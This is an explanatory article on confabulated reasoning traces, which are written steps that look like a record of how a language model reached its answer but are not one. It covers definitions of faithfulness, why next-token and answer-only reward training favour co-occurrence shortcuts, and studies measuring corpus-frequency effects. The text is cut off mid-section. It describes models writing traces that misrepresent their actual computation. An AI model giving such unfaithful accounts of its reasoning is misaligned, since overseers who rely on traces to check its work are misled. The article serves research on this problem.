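# Confabulated reasoning traces: when language models write plausible steps from co-occurrence instead of computing them

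## Reasoning traces, and what it means to confabulate one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. These models answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, such as a line for each operation in a sum or pages of trial and error for a planning problem. The text of those steps is called a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought in much of the literature.

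Reasoning traces look like a record of how a model reached its answer, and people rely on them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used such traces. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. But a trace can look right only because similar words often appear together in the training data, while the model reached the answer some other way. A confabulated step is a plausible step that the model would have written regardless of how it computed the answer.

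### How models come to write traces

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write text generation as a recursion. Let S₀ be the user's input and M the network together with its random choice of a token. Then

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ appends the new token. Within each cycle the network computes a great deal, in the form of activations: lists of numbers at each layer and word position. The next cycle starts from the text alone. Real systems do keep some activations in a cache, but only to save the cost of recomputing them from the same tokens.

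Levy and colleagues compare a model writing a reasoning trace to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each loss. That person would write down intermediate results. They might also do several sums in their head between words, or use a private shorthand, so an onlooker could misunderstand their method.

The easiest way to get a trace is to prompt for one. The user shows a few worked examples or adds "let's think step by step", and a model whose training text included many worked solutions writes out steps too. Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples that each contain a problem, a trace and a solution. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list where those traces come from: people write them, search programs log them as they run, or other language models generate them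 and developers filter the results, often checking only that the final answer is right.

The third way is reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known published case. The model generates its own traces and answers, an external checker marks the answers, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct answers. The reward depends only on the answer, so a trace with a false step gets the same reward as a sound one if both reach the correct answer.

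The model may work out the next step, or it may use a co-occurrence heuristic, choosing a word or step because it often appeared near the same surface cues in training. A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a word, a number or a format, that is visible without solving the problem. In school arithmetic, "each" tends to go with multiplication and "left" with subtraction, and a model that has learned only these associations will still write the right operations for many textbook problems. The heuristic becomes unreliable out of distribution, on problems that differ from the training examples in some stated respect, such as length, depth or format.

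A trace-predicting model is any model trained on example traces to produce new ones. Some are solvers, which write a trace before giving their own answer. Others are activation readers, which are language models trained to turn another model's activations into text, either by answering questions about them (activation oracles) or by describing them (activation verbalizers). Activation readers are of interest when there is no written trace. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how latent reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI repeatedly update a hidden state or a continuous "thought token" before they produce any words, so internal vectors take the place of written steps.

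Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw traces of their production models, and that users may get a tidied summary instead. The summary can be inaccurate about the trace, just as the trace can be inaccurate about the computation.

### Where the word comes from

Confabulation began as a clinical term. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Korsakoff's accounts of amnesic patients and to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated spontaneous, dream-like confabulation from the kind that fills a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient, Henry, who has been married for 30 years but says it has been 4 months. When asked how he has four children, he says they are adopted. He fills the gap with something plausible and believes it. In split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected,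 the speaking hemisphere will explain actions that the other one started, without access to the real cause. Healthy people do much the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

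*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models as a "structural analog," in which a model asked for an explanation returns probable text without access to the causes that the text describes. The comparison concerns where the account comes from, so it requires no view on whether a model believes anything. Henry's story about his adopted children and the shoppers' reasons came from a general sense of what would be plausible, and the actual events had little influence on them.

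AI researchers also use "confabulation" for something quite different. In their 2024 paper on semantic entropy, Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues use it only for factual claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model's answer to the same question changes when only the random seed changes. Their test samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, about 0.69. A confabulated trace can score 0 on this test because the model may write the same steps every time. Those steps may all be true of the problem and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

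*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulated" in a more closely related sense, to describe a pattern in time. The pattern depends on answer commitment, the point at which the final answer can be read from a model's activations and no longer changes. Researchers look for that point with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from activations. They can also cut the trace short at successive steps and measure the model's confidence in its answers, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does. Li and colleagues call a step confabulated if their readout of the answer hardly changes while the model writes the step and disagrees with what the trace has revealed so far. They offer this as a descriptive label. Timing can't establish whether a step is confabulated in the sense used above, because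 a step written after commitment may still report accurately how the model reached its answer, and one written earlier may be boilerplate.

### Four properties that come apart

Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left? The correct answer is 16. A trace is valid if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the last step gives the quantity asked for. A written step is load-bearing if removing or altering it changes the answer, and a trace is load-bearing if the answer depends on its steps in this way. A trace is faithful if it correctly reports the computation that produced the answer.

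| What the model writes | What happened inside | Correct answer | Valid | Load-bearing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 20 = 16. | The network multiplied, wrote 36, read it back and subtracted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 20 = 16. | The network retrieved 16 from a memorised copy of the problem, then wrote the steps | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 × 12 = 46. 46 − 20 = 16. | The network wrote each product with 10 added and took the 10 off before subtracting | Yes | No | Yes | No |
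| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 20 = 56. | The network multiplied, wrote 36, read it back and added | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two traces are identical, so reading them can't distinguish the two networks, but an experiment can. If we change the written 36 to 37 and let each network continue, the first answers 17 and the second still answers 16.

The trace with 46 in it is private shorthand, like the notes on the whiteboard, though it looks like a mistake that happened to lead to the right answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads produces 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well. Even without this shift, a trace that the program depends on may be a poor explanation. The program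 needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but someone who saw only these results could not tell which procedure had produced them.

The last row shows the reverse case, a trace that faithfully records a bad method. This trace is more useful for finding the fault than the flawless one in the second row.

A model can also produce a valid trace and then a wrong answer, if it writes 16 at the end of its working and then gives some other number. Kambhampati and colleagues report this kind of mismatch in models fine-tuned for question answering, along with correct answers that followed incorrect traces.

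Definitions of faithfulness vary. Barez and colleagues set four conditions: the steps must be causally relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They apply the last condition less strictly because a model may itself reason badly. The trace can be a simplified causal model of the computation and need not mention every internal operation. They also define a weaker grade, the causal trace, in which the steps contribute to the answer but other important causes are left out.

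The first two of these conditions are close to what "load-bearing" means in the table. That property is kept separate because an activation reader's report may describe another model's computation perfectly without having played any part in that model's answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the movement of information through internal states and its gradual expression in the visible text. The text alone can therefore never establish faithfulness.

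### The criterion

To find out whether a trace reflects the computation behind an answer, keep the question and the answer as they are, change the computation, and see whether the trace changes too. Write q for the question, a for the answer, z for the internal computation and T for the trace. Then T is confabulated relative to z if

P(T | q, a, do(z)) is the same for every z

where z ranges over the computations that lead from q to a. The notation do(z), from the theory of causal inference, means that an experimenter sets the computation and does not simply wait to see which one occurs. Waiting would not be enough, because some third factor, such as a chance choice of opening word, could steer both the computation and the wording that follows.

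The condition amounts to saying that the trace is no evidence about the computation. Suppose an experimenter picks one of two computations, z₁ or z₂, and shows someone only the trace. By Bayes' rule, that person's odds should change by the factor

P(T | q, a, do(z₁)) / P(T | q, a, do(z₂))

Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 20 = 16." nine times in ten, whether it has multiplied or retrieved the answer from memory. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so a reader who began at even odds between multiplication and retrieval stays there. If the model wrote those steps only three times in ten after retrieval, the ratio would be 3, and the reader's odds would become three to one in favour of multiplication. The two probabilities will rarely be exactly equal in real models, so confabulation in this sense comes in degrees.

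A confabulated trace can be accurate by accident, since nothing in the formula requires it to be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, reached a similar position about human memory. In one of his cases, Jane is severely depressed, believes that nobody likes her, and misremembers every friendly encounter as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really does dislike her, and later seems to remember that dislike. The memory is accurate, but Jane would have had it however Jennifer had behaved, so on Bernecker's account she does not remember the dislike.

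Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that comes close to this test in people. Participants read a job applicant's file, judged the applicant, and reported how particular details, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail. Participants' reports of what affected how much they liked the applicant correlated 0.89 with the observers' guesses and −0.31 with the true effects. For judgments of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with them. Having made the judgment gave participants no visible advantage in reporting what affected it, even when their reports were accurate.

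The criterion is uninformative when only one computation can lead from q to a, because every trace then satisfies it trivially. A useful test needs a question with at least two workable ways to reach the same answer, such as one that a model can either calculate or recall.

The other limit concerns solvers, whose traces are part of their own computation. In the first row of the table, the network writes 36 and then uses it, so fixing the whole computation also fixes part of the trace, and the formula partly compares the trace with itself. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that this is normal on hard tasks because the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. For a solver, then, z has to mean the computation up to the moment it writes a given step, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the answer depends on that step. The answer can depend on a step even if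 the step carries no information about the computation that produced it. Activation readers are easier to test because the activations come from a separate network. An experimenter can swap the activations while keeping the question and answer fixed, and see whether the description changes.

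## Why training on traces rewards co-occurrence

Whatever the source of the example traces, developers usually train on them in the same way. The network reads a problem X and the beginning of its example trace, then predicts the next token. For a trace T made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | X, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and training adjusts the network to make this sum small on average. The loss depends only on the probabilities. If one network works out that a problem calls for subtraction, and another has merely seen "left" near many minus signs, they have the same loss whenever they give the minus sign the same probability.

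### What a surface cue is worth

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and predicting a fair coin flip costs 1 bit. The best predictor that uses the whole question has an average loss of H(T|X). This is the entropy of the trace given the question, the uncertainty that remains because several different traces may suit one problem. A predictor that reads only some surface cues S of the question, along with the trace so far, can do no better than H(T|S). Since the cues are part of the question, the difference is

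H(T|S) − H(T|X) = I(T; X | S)

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much information about the trace the rest of the question adds to the cues, and it is the most that training can gain by replacing cues with computation. This maximum shrinks as the cues become more reliable, and it is zero if they always point to the right trace in the training data.

Suppose that a step requires either addition or subtraction, that the two are equally common, and that the full question always settles which is right. A predictor with no information loses 1 bit on the choice. A cue that picks the right operation 95% of the time cuts the average loss to

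−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

So the cue removes 0.71 bits and leaves only 0.29 for computation to remove.

| Reliability of the cue | Bits the cue removes | Bits left for computation | Chance that five independent steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 95% |

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. A predictor that gives 0.95 probability to the operation the cue suggests will therefore write that operation every time, and it will fail every problem where the cue suggests the wrong operation. For example, given "A baker has 20 rolls left after selling 16. How many did she bake?", a predictor that ties "left" to subtraction writes 20 − 16 = 4. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem requires addition, 20 + 16 = 36.

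The 5% of problems that don't follow the cue have a loss of 4.3 bits each, against 0.07 for the rest, so they account for three quarters of the remaining average loss of 0.29 bits. A network can reduce this loss by learning to solve the problems, but also by memorising the exceptions or finding another cue.

### Logic puzzles and the number of rules

In an early study, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues generated small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("if smart and cautious, sad"), and asks whether another statement about Alice follows. They trained BERT, an older language model, to answer true or false. BERT wrote no trace, so the experiment concerns how cues replace logic in an answer, and only by extension how they shape written steps.

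BERT has the capacity to solve these puzzles. The researchers set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of deduction, and this version solved every puzzle that needed up to ten rounds. Training did not produce this solution. On fresh puzzles from the same generator, the trained model scored 95.5% even at six rounds, the hardest level. The researchers then generated puzzles in a different order, first deciding which statements were true and then choosing facts and rules to fit. The rules of logic were the same, but accuracy at six rounds fell to 57.3%, not far above chance.

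One cue was the number of rules. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a puzzle with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". Of the training puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% had that answer, so a model could get most of them right just by counting the rules. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules barely helped predict the answer, a newly trained model scored 68.1% on puzzles where the original model had scored 57.3%.

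Removing cues one at a time soon becomes impractical, because cues combine to predict the answer more strongly. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The share was 97.5% among those that also had a certain average rule length, and 99.1% among those that had exactly 58 rules as well, which left 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Balancing that single combination would have required generating at least 55 times as much data.

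### Correct earlier steps as a cue

The loss above uses teacher forcing, which means the model always predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. When people use the model, it has to build on its own tokens, and small errors can compound. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%.

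That familiar objection rests on the assumption that the network has at least learned to predict each token well when the earlier ones are correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it may not have. The correct earlier steps can be such a good cue to the next token that the network never learns the hard part of the task. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped when its trainer gave an involuntary sign.

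Their test case is the path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead away from a central start node. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. For example:

- Connections: 5→1, 4→7, 9→5, 2→8, 4→9, 7→2
- Start: 4
- Goal: 1
- Correct path: 4, 9, 5, 1

The only real decision is whether to go from 4 to 7 or to 9. Working backwards from the goal, from 1 to 5 to 9, makes this easy. But in training the network receives the correct 9 before it has to predict 5, so it can find the one connection that starts with 9 and copy the other end. The same lookup then gives 1, so the network can predict every node after the first choice without using the goal.

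The researchers trained GPT-2-style models and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of one shape. The models fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, as random guessing would. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end in almost every setting, whether or not it held the goal. Every connection in such a path is real, so the path looks deliberate even when the model guessed which arm to take.

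The network fails here because the solution is hard to find in training. The loss decomposition alone does not explain the failure. With two arms, the lookup removes all of the loss except 1 bit for the first choice, which is a larger incentive than the 0.29 bits in the arithmetic example. To predict the first node, the network has to chain several backward lookups, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a chain with one wrong link does no better than chance. If each of five links had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 100,000 would lower the loss, and nothing would guide training towards it. The network could have learned the individual links by predicting the later nodes, but it already predicts those with the shortcut.

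Two changes to training support this account. Reversing the target path, so that the model wrote the goal first, allowed even models trained from scratch to learn the task. Hiding the correct earlier nodes forced the model to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Some models learned the easier graphs this way, but most could not fit even the training data.

The reversed version also suggests that a useful trace would write out the backward search before the first node, so that the network could learn each link from the text. Worked solutions often leave that search out. A textbook proof may open with the right substitution without showing how its author found it, and a model trained on many such proofs may learn to write confident opening lines without learning how to choose them.

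Researchers disagree about how far this applies to next-token training in general. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the broader claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited." Small models learned small path-star graphs with ordinary teacher forcing once Frydenlund masked or replaced some of the earlier nodes during training, or trained the models to rank all the nodes still to come. Even with these changes, models succeeded less often as the graphs grew. On this view, the shortcut is not the only cause of failure. The unmodified task also gives the network no smaller versions of the backward search to learn from, and changes that supply them make the task learnable even if the shortcut remains available.

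*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. On graphs with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data was used, but reached 100% with 500,000 examples when the model predicted one extra token. The models trained on multi-token prediction attended to the goal first and then traced the path backwards. On binary trees, where the path forks at every step and the lookup shortcut does not work, ordinary training improved with more data but still trailed multi-token prediction in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic problem in which all the variables have to fit together, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. The gain on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

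The evidence therefore suggests a fault in the training process, since these networks can represent the solution and can learn it with modest changes to the objective. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models already use multi-token prediction, so results from plain next-token training may overstate the problem for them.

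### Rewarding only the answer

In reinforcement learning, the model no longer has a teacher's correct steps to imitate, but DeepSeek's reward still didn't depend on whether the steps were valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, also learned largely from whether the final answer was correct. Other methods score individual steps, but neither model was trained with them.

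Some pressure towards good steps remains, since they often help to produce good answers. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out how strong it is in a simplified model. At each step the network picks one of several ready-made operations, and training reinforces the traces that end in an accepted answer. For a given choice at a given step, they define the ratio

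ρ = P(correct answer | the model makes this choice) / P(correct answer | it makes another choice)

The average update to that choice is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training strengthens the choice if ρ is above 1 and weakens it if ρ is below 1. If the chance of a correct answer is the same whatever the model writes at a step, ρ is 1 and the average update is zero. On average, training then leaves a false statement at that step as likely as it was before, just as it would a true one.

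Training can even push towards wrong steps. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 and 1 is always correct, while writing 2 and 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1. If the untrained model writes 1 with probability p at each step, it succeeds with probability p when its first digit is 1 and (1 − p)/2 when its first digit is 2. Starting with 1 is therefore more successful only when p is above one third. A model that starts at p = 0.2 succeeds twice as often after first writing 2, so training reinforces the 2s and the model settles at 50% accuracy, even though always writing 1s would give 100%.

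The same theory is encouraging when each correct step clearly raises the chance of success. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then finds the correct sequence, in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. The bound also depends on the chance that an answer is accepted despite a wrong step. It is ten times as large when that chance is 95% as when it is 50%. The theory assumes that the network already has the right operations and only needs to select them, so it can't show how a network would acquire new ones.

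Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle-like tasks with rewards for correct answers. To measure how much the answer depended on the trace, they cut the trace off at each token, had the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its answer with the probability after the full trace. Over training, this dependence fell in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also gave a second model the trace without the question, to see whether the trace alone pointed to the same answer. That measure fell in 17 tasks.

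On tasks where both measures ended near zero, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better, so the traces had contributed little. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This is roughly what we would expect from the ratio ρ if the model could not solve those tasks without useful steps, though Yu and colleagues did not measure ρ. A small amount of training on good traces beforehand raised both measures, and so did an extra reward for the measures themselves, with no loss of accuracy. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

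### When chained associations amount to inference

Co-occurrence can supply the steps of reasoning as well as substitute for it. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Articles about France mention that its capital is Paris, and articles about Paris describe its oceanic climate, but few texts discuss France's capital and its climate together. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen.

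In symbols, suppose that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true and 10% of the time when A is false, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. When A is true, the chance of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If A is true half the time, C is true 45% of the time overall. A model that has never seen A and C together tends to estimate the chance of C as 45%, even when A is true. A model that first writes a value for B, and averages over several such traces, gets close to 73%.

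The researchers proved a version of this for variables in a chain and tested it on more complicated networks. They built ten networks of 100 linked yes-or-no variables and trained a small language model on a million samples from each. Each sample showed only a local neighbourhood of linked variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models were clearly more accurate on those pairs when they first wrote out intermediate variables of their own choosing. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the benefit came from the steps' content, not their length.

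Two controls show when writing steps helps. In the first, the researchers grouped variables by the links of a different network, so variables that appeared together had little influence on each other. The training data had plenty of co-occurrence but no dependable steps to chain, and the models' estimates stayed near the overall frequencies. Only 34% of their traces included enough variables to capture the full influence of one variable in the pair on the other, compared with 70% after training on true neighbourhoods. In the second control, each sample showed nearly all the variables, and writing steps gave no real advantage. Even when the researchers held no pairs out of this data, direct prediction needed more than three times as much training to match the model that trained only on neighbourhoods and wrote steps.

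Co-occurrence supports inference when the things that appear together depend on each other and each step in the text uses the result of the one before. The pairing of "left" with a minus sign fails the first condition whenever the story calls for addition. In experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, when two variables had often appeared together in training, the models predicted one from the other almost perfectly without any trace, which suggests that unnecessary steps are likely in such cases.

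Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, examine the second condition, that the text carries each result forward. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training traces listed only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides", "divide both sides by −4"), while others also restated the equation after each one.

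| Training examples | Correct answers | Correct answers that followed wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% | – |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| Operations and the equation after each | 97.3% | 0% |

The list of operations added almost nothing to accuracy, although it reads like a method. To choose the next operation from such a list, the model has to combine the original equation with everything done so far. If the trace restates the equation after each operation, the model needs only the last line. There are far fewer of these transitions from one line to the next than complete solutions, and Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to cover most solutions grows at most in proportion to the number of transitions. A model can therefore learn the transitions from a small sample and combine them into solutions it has never seen.

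Greater length does not explain the gain. In a second task, the model answered questions about where characters in a story would look for an object. Traces that kept a running record of every object and belief led to 86.6% accuracy. Traces of broadly similar length that described only the change at each step led to 43.8%, below the 69.4% from brief notes of the key sentences.

When a model relies on its written steps, errors in those steps also affect its answers. When the researchers inserted an equation from another problem, the model that restated the equation after every operation tended to solve the inserted one. When they replaced 30% of the operations with random ones, this model gave 190 correct answers, while the model that wrote only operations gave 428. The second model did better because its answers depended less on what it had written.

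Larger models appear to use local structure too. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two open reasoning models, to the question and the most recent part of their own trace. With a window about a tenth as long as the average trace, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 80% on the harder MATH-500. When the 14B model was instead given a similar number of earlier tokens chosen at random, it kept 0% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH-500. These models evidently need mostly recent text to continue, but the test does not show how much of each step they compute from that text and how much they produce from learned co-occurrence.

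## Measuring how far corpus frequency drives each written step

If a model chooses its steps by co-occurrence, it should favor words that often appear together in its training text. Outsiders can rarely check this because most developers keep that text private, but the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open models, is public. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the tokens in OLMo 2's reasoning traces with counts from a searchable pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict words.

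Their method, STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization), measures co-occurrence, so it uses "memorization" in a broad sense. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves the word for near-exact reproduction of a training text and treats predictions driven by learned co-occurrence as something different.

### Comparing a model's choices with corpus counts

At each position in a trace, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates for the next token and looks up how often each one occurs in the corpus together with some part of the context. The score is the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the counts, which compares how the two rank the candidates. If d is the difference between a candidate's places in the two rankings, and there are no ties, then

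ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (20 × (20² − 1)) = 1 − Σd² / 1330

A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Each token gets three scores, which use different parts of the context:

- **Local:** how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it. STIM uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus followed by the token the model chose.
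- **Mid-range:** how often each candidate occurs together with earlier parts of the model's own answer. STIM finds the shortest stretch of the answer that still leads the model to write the same token, then uses the five most influential tokens in it.
- **Long-range:** how often each candidate occurs together with the five most influential tokens in the question.

A token's overall score is the highest of the three, and its dominant source is the part of the context that produced that score. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a similar correlation but computes one value for a whole sequence, which could hide a single bad token.

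Most of the tests used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The counts came from searching Dolma 1.7, which Li and colleagues give as the model's pretraining corpus, with a tool called Infini-gram. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) warns that Infini-gram mainly splits text into tokens the way Llama 2 does, so its counts are approximate for models that split text differently.

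One example asks how many times "pitanga" appears in a list of pitangas and yumberries, two kinds of fruit. The model goes through the list item by item and then writes that "pitanga" appears 5 times, at positions 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10. The list printed in the paper has nine fruits, six of them pitangas. The wrong token "5" has a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. By the formula above, a score of 0.81 means that a candidate's positions in the two rankings typically differ by between three and four places, compared with about eight for unrelated rankings.

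The model's preferences among the candidates therefore closely matched how often each one follows the preceding words in the corpus, where "appearing 5" is a common phrase. They were almost unrelated to how often each candidate occurs alongside the words of the question. Li and colleagues conclude that frequent local patterns influenced the model more than counting did.

The score alone can't show that frequency caused the error. The model could have counted unreliably and given similar probabilities to 4, 5 and 6. Small numbers are also more common than large ones in ordinary text, so the local score could be high even if frequency had no influence on the choice. To test for a causal effect, an experimenter would have to change the frequency, for instance by retraining the model without texts that contain "appearing 5", and see whether the answer changed.

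Scores based on 20 candidates are also noisy. Unrelated rankings give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the mid-range score of 0.24 is unremarkable. The highest of three such scores averages about 0.19 if they are independent, even when frequency has no effect.

### Familiar and rare problems

Li and colleagues tested four tasks, each in a familiar and a rare version. The applied maths problems came from GSM8K. Their rare versions used larger numbers, decimals or base 2, in which 10 CDs at $15 each became 1010 CDs at $1111. The formula task used the bare calculations from the same problems. In the counting task, the rare lists were longer or named less common fruits. The capitalization task was to put a lower-case book title into title case or, in the rare version, to capitalize only the first letter of the last word.

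| Task | Familiar, with steps | Rare, with steps | Familiar, answered directly | Rare, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | 82.0% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalization | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The fall from 82.0% to 25.6% in applied maths could come from reliance on familiar patterns, from the greater difficulty of the rare problems, or from both, and the table can't separate the two causes. Even a model that calculates each step will make more mistakes with long numbers and base-2 arithmetic.

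Li and colleagues also argue that writing steps makes the model more dependent on familiar inputs, because the accuracy gap between familiar and rare problems is wider with steps. For formulas, the gap is 50.5 percentage points with steps and 22.0 without. However, steps raised accuracy proportionally more on the rare formulas (by a factor of 3.5) than on the familiar ones (2.7).

Writing out steps hurt accuracy most clearly on capitalization. OLMo 2 got 87.5% of familiar titles right when it answered directly but 26.7% when it wrote steps first. This is probably because it could recall a well-known title whole, while working through the title in steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. Steps helped slightly when the required format was unusual and recall was less useful.

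The researchers sampled 200 wrong answers for each version of each task. To find the first wrong step in each trace, they used VersaPRM, a model trained to score reasoning steps from 0 to 1, and took the first substantive step that scored below 0.9. GPT-4o then picked out the wrong tokens in that step.

In every task, local frequency was most often the dominant source of wrong tokens. Its share was highest, at 67%, on familiar applied maths problems, and fell to 47% on the rare versions. Each of the three sources would get about a third by chance, because one has to come first even when all the correlations are weak. A repeat with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave 57% on the familiar problems and 42% on the rare versions.

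A high score also helps locate errors. In applied maths, the token with the highest overall score in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens about 46% of the time, compared with 16% for a token chosen at random. Choosing at random from only the number tokens would be a stricter baseline, since many wrong tokens in arithmetic are presumably numbers.

Frequent continuations are often correct, however, as 4 is after "2 + 2 =". Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on familiar problems, and wrong steps had higher scores only on rare problems. The differences were small in the 7-billion-parameter model, where correct examples averaged 0.392 and wrong ones 0.356 on familiar problems, compared with 0.443 and 0.468 on rare ones. A high score alone is therefore not a sign of error.

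These results also depend on automatic graders. To check VersaPRM, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o look for wrong tokens in the steps VersaPRM had selected, and they report that it failed to find one in at most 2.5% of those steps. But the prompt they print states that the step is wrong and requires GPT-4o to choose at least one token, so the low failure rate is weak evidence that the steps were wrong.

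### When a likely answer overrides the steps

An older experiment separates frequency from difficulty more cleanly. It uses shift ciphers, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, known as rot-3, CAT becomes FDW. The reader decodes the message by moving the letters back. A shift of 25 is easy to decode because moving each letter one place forward gives the same result. If difficulty depends on the number of places, rot-13 is therefore the hardest shift. But rot-13 is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

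Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave this task to three leading models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They prompted the models to decode one letter per line and then write the whole word. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", graded by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to them.

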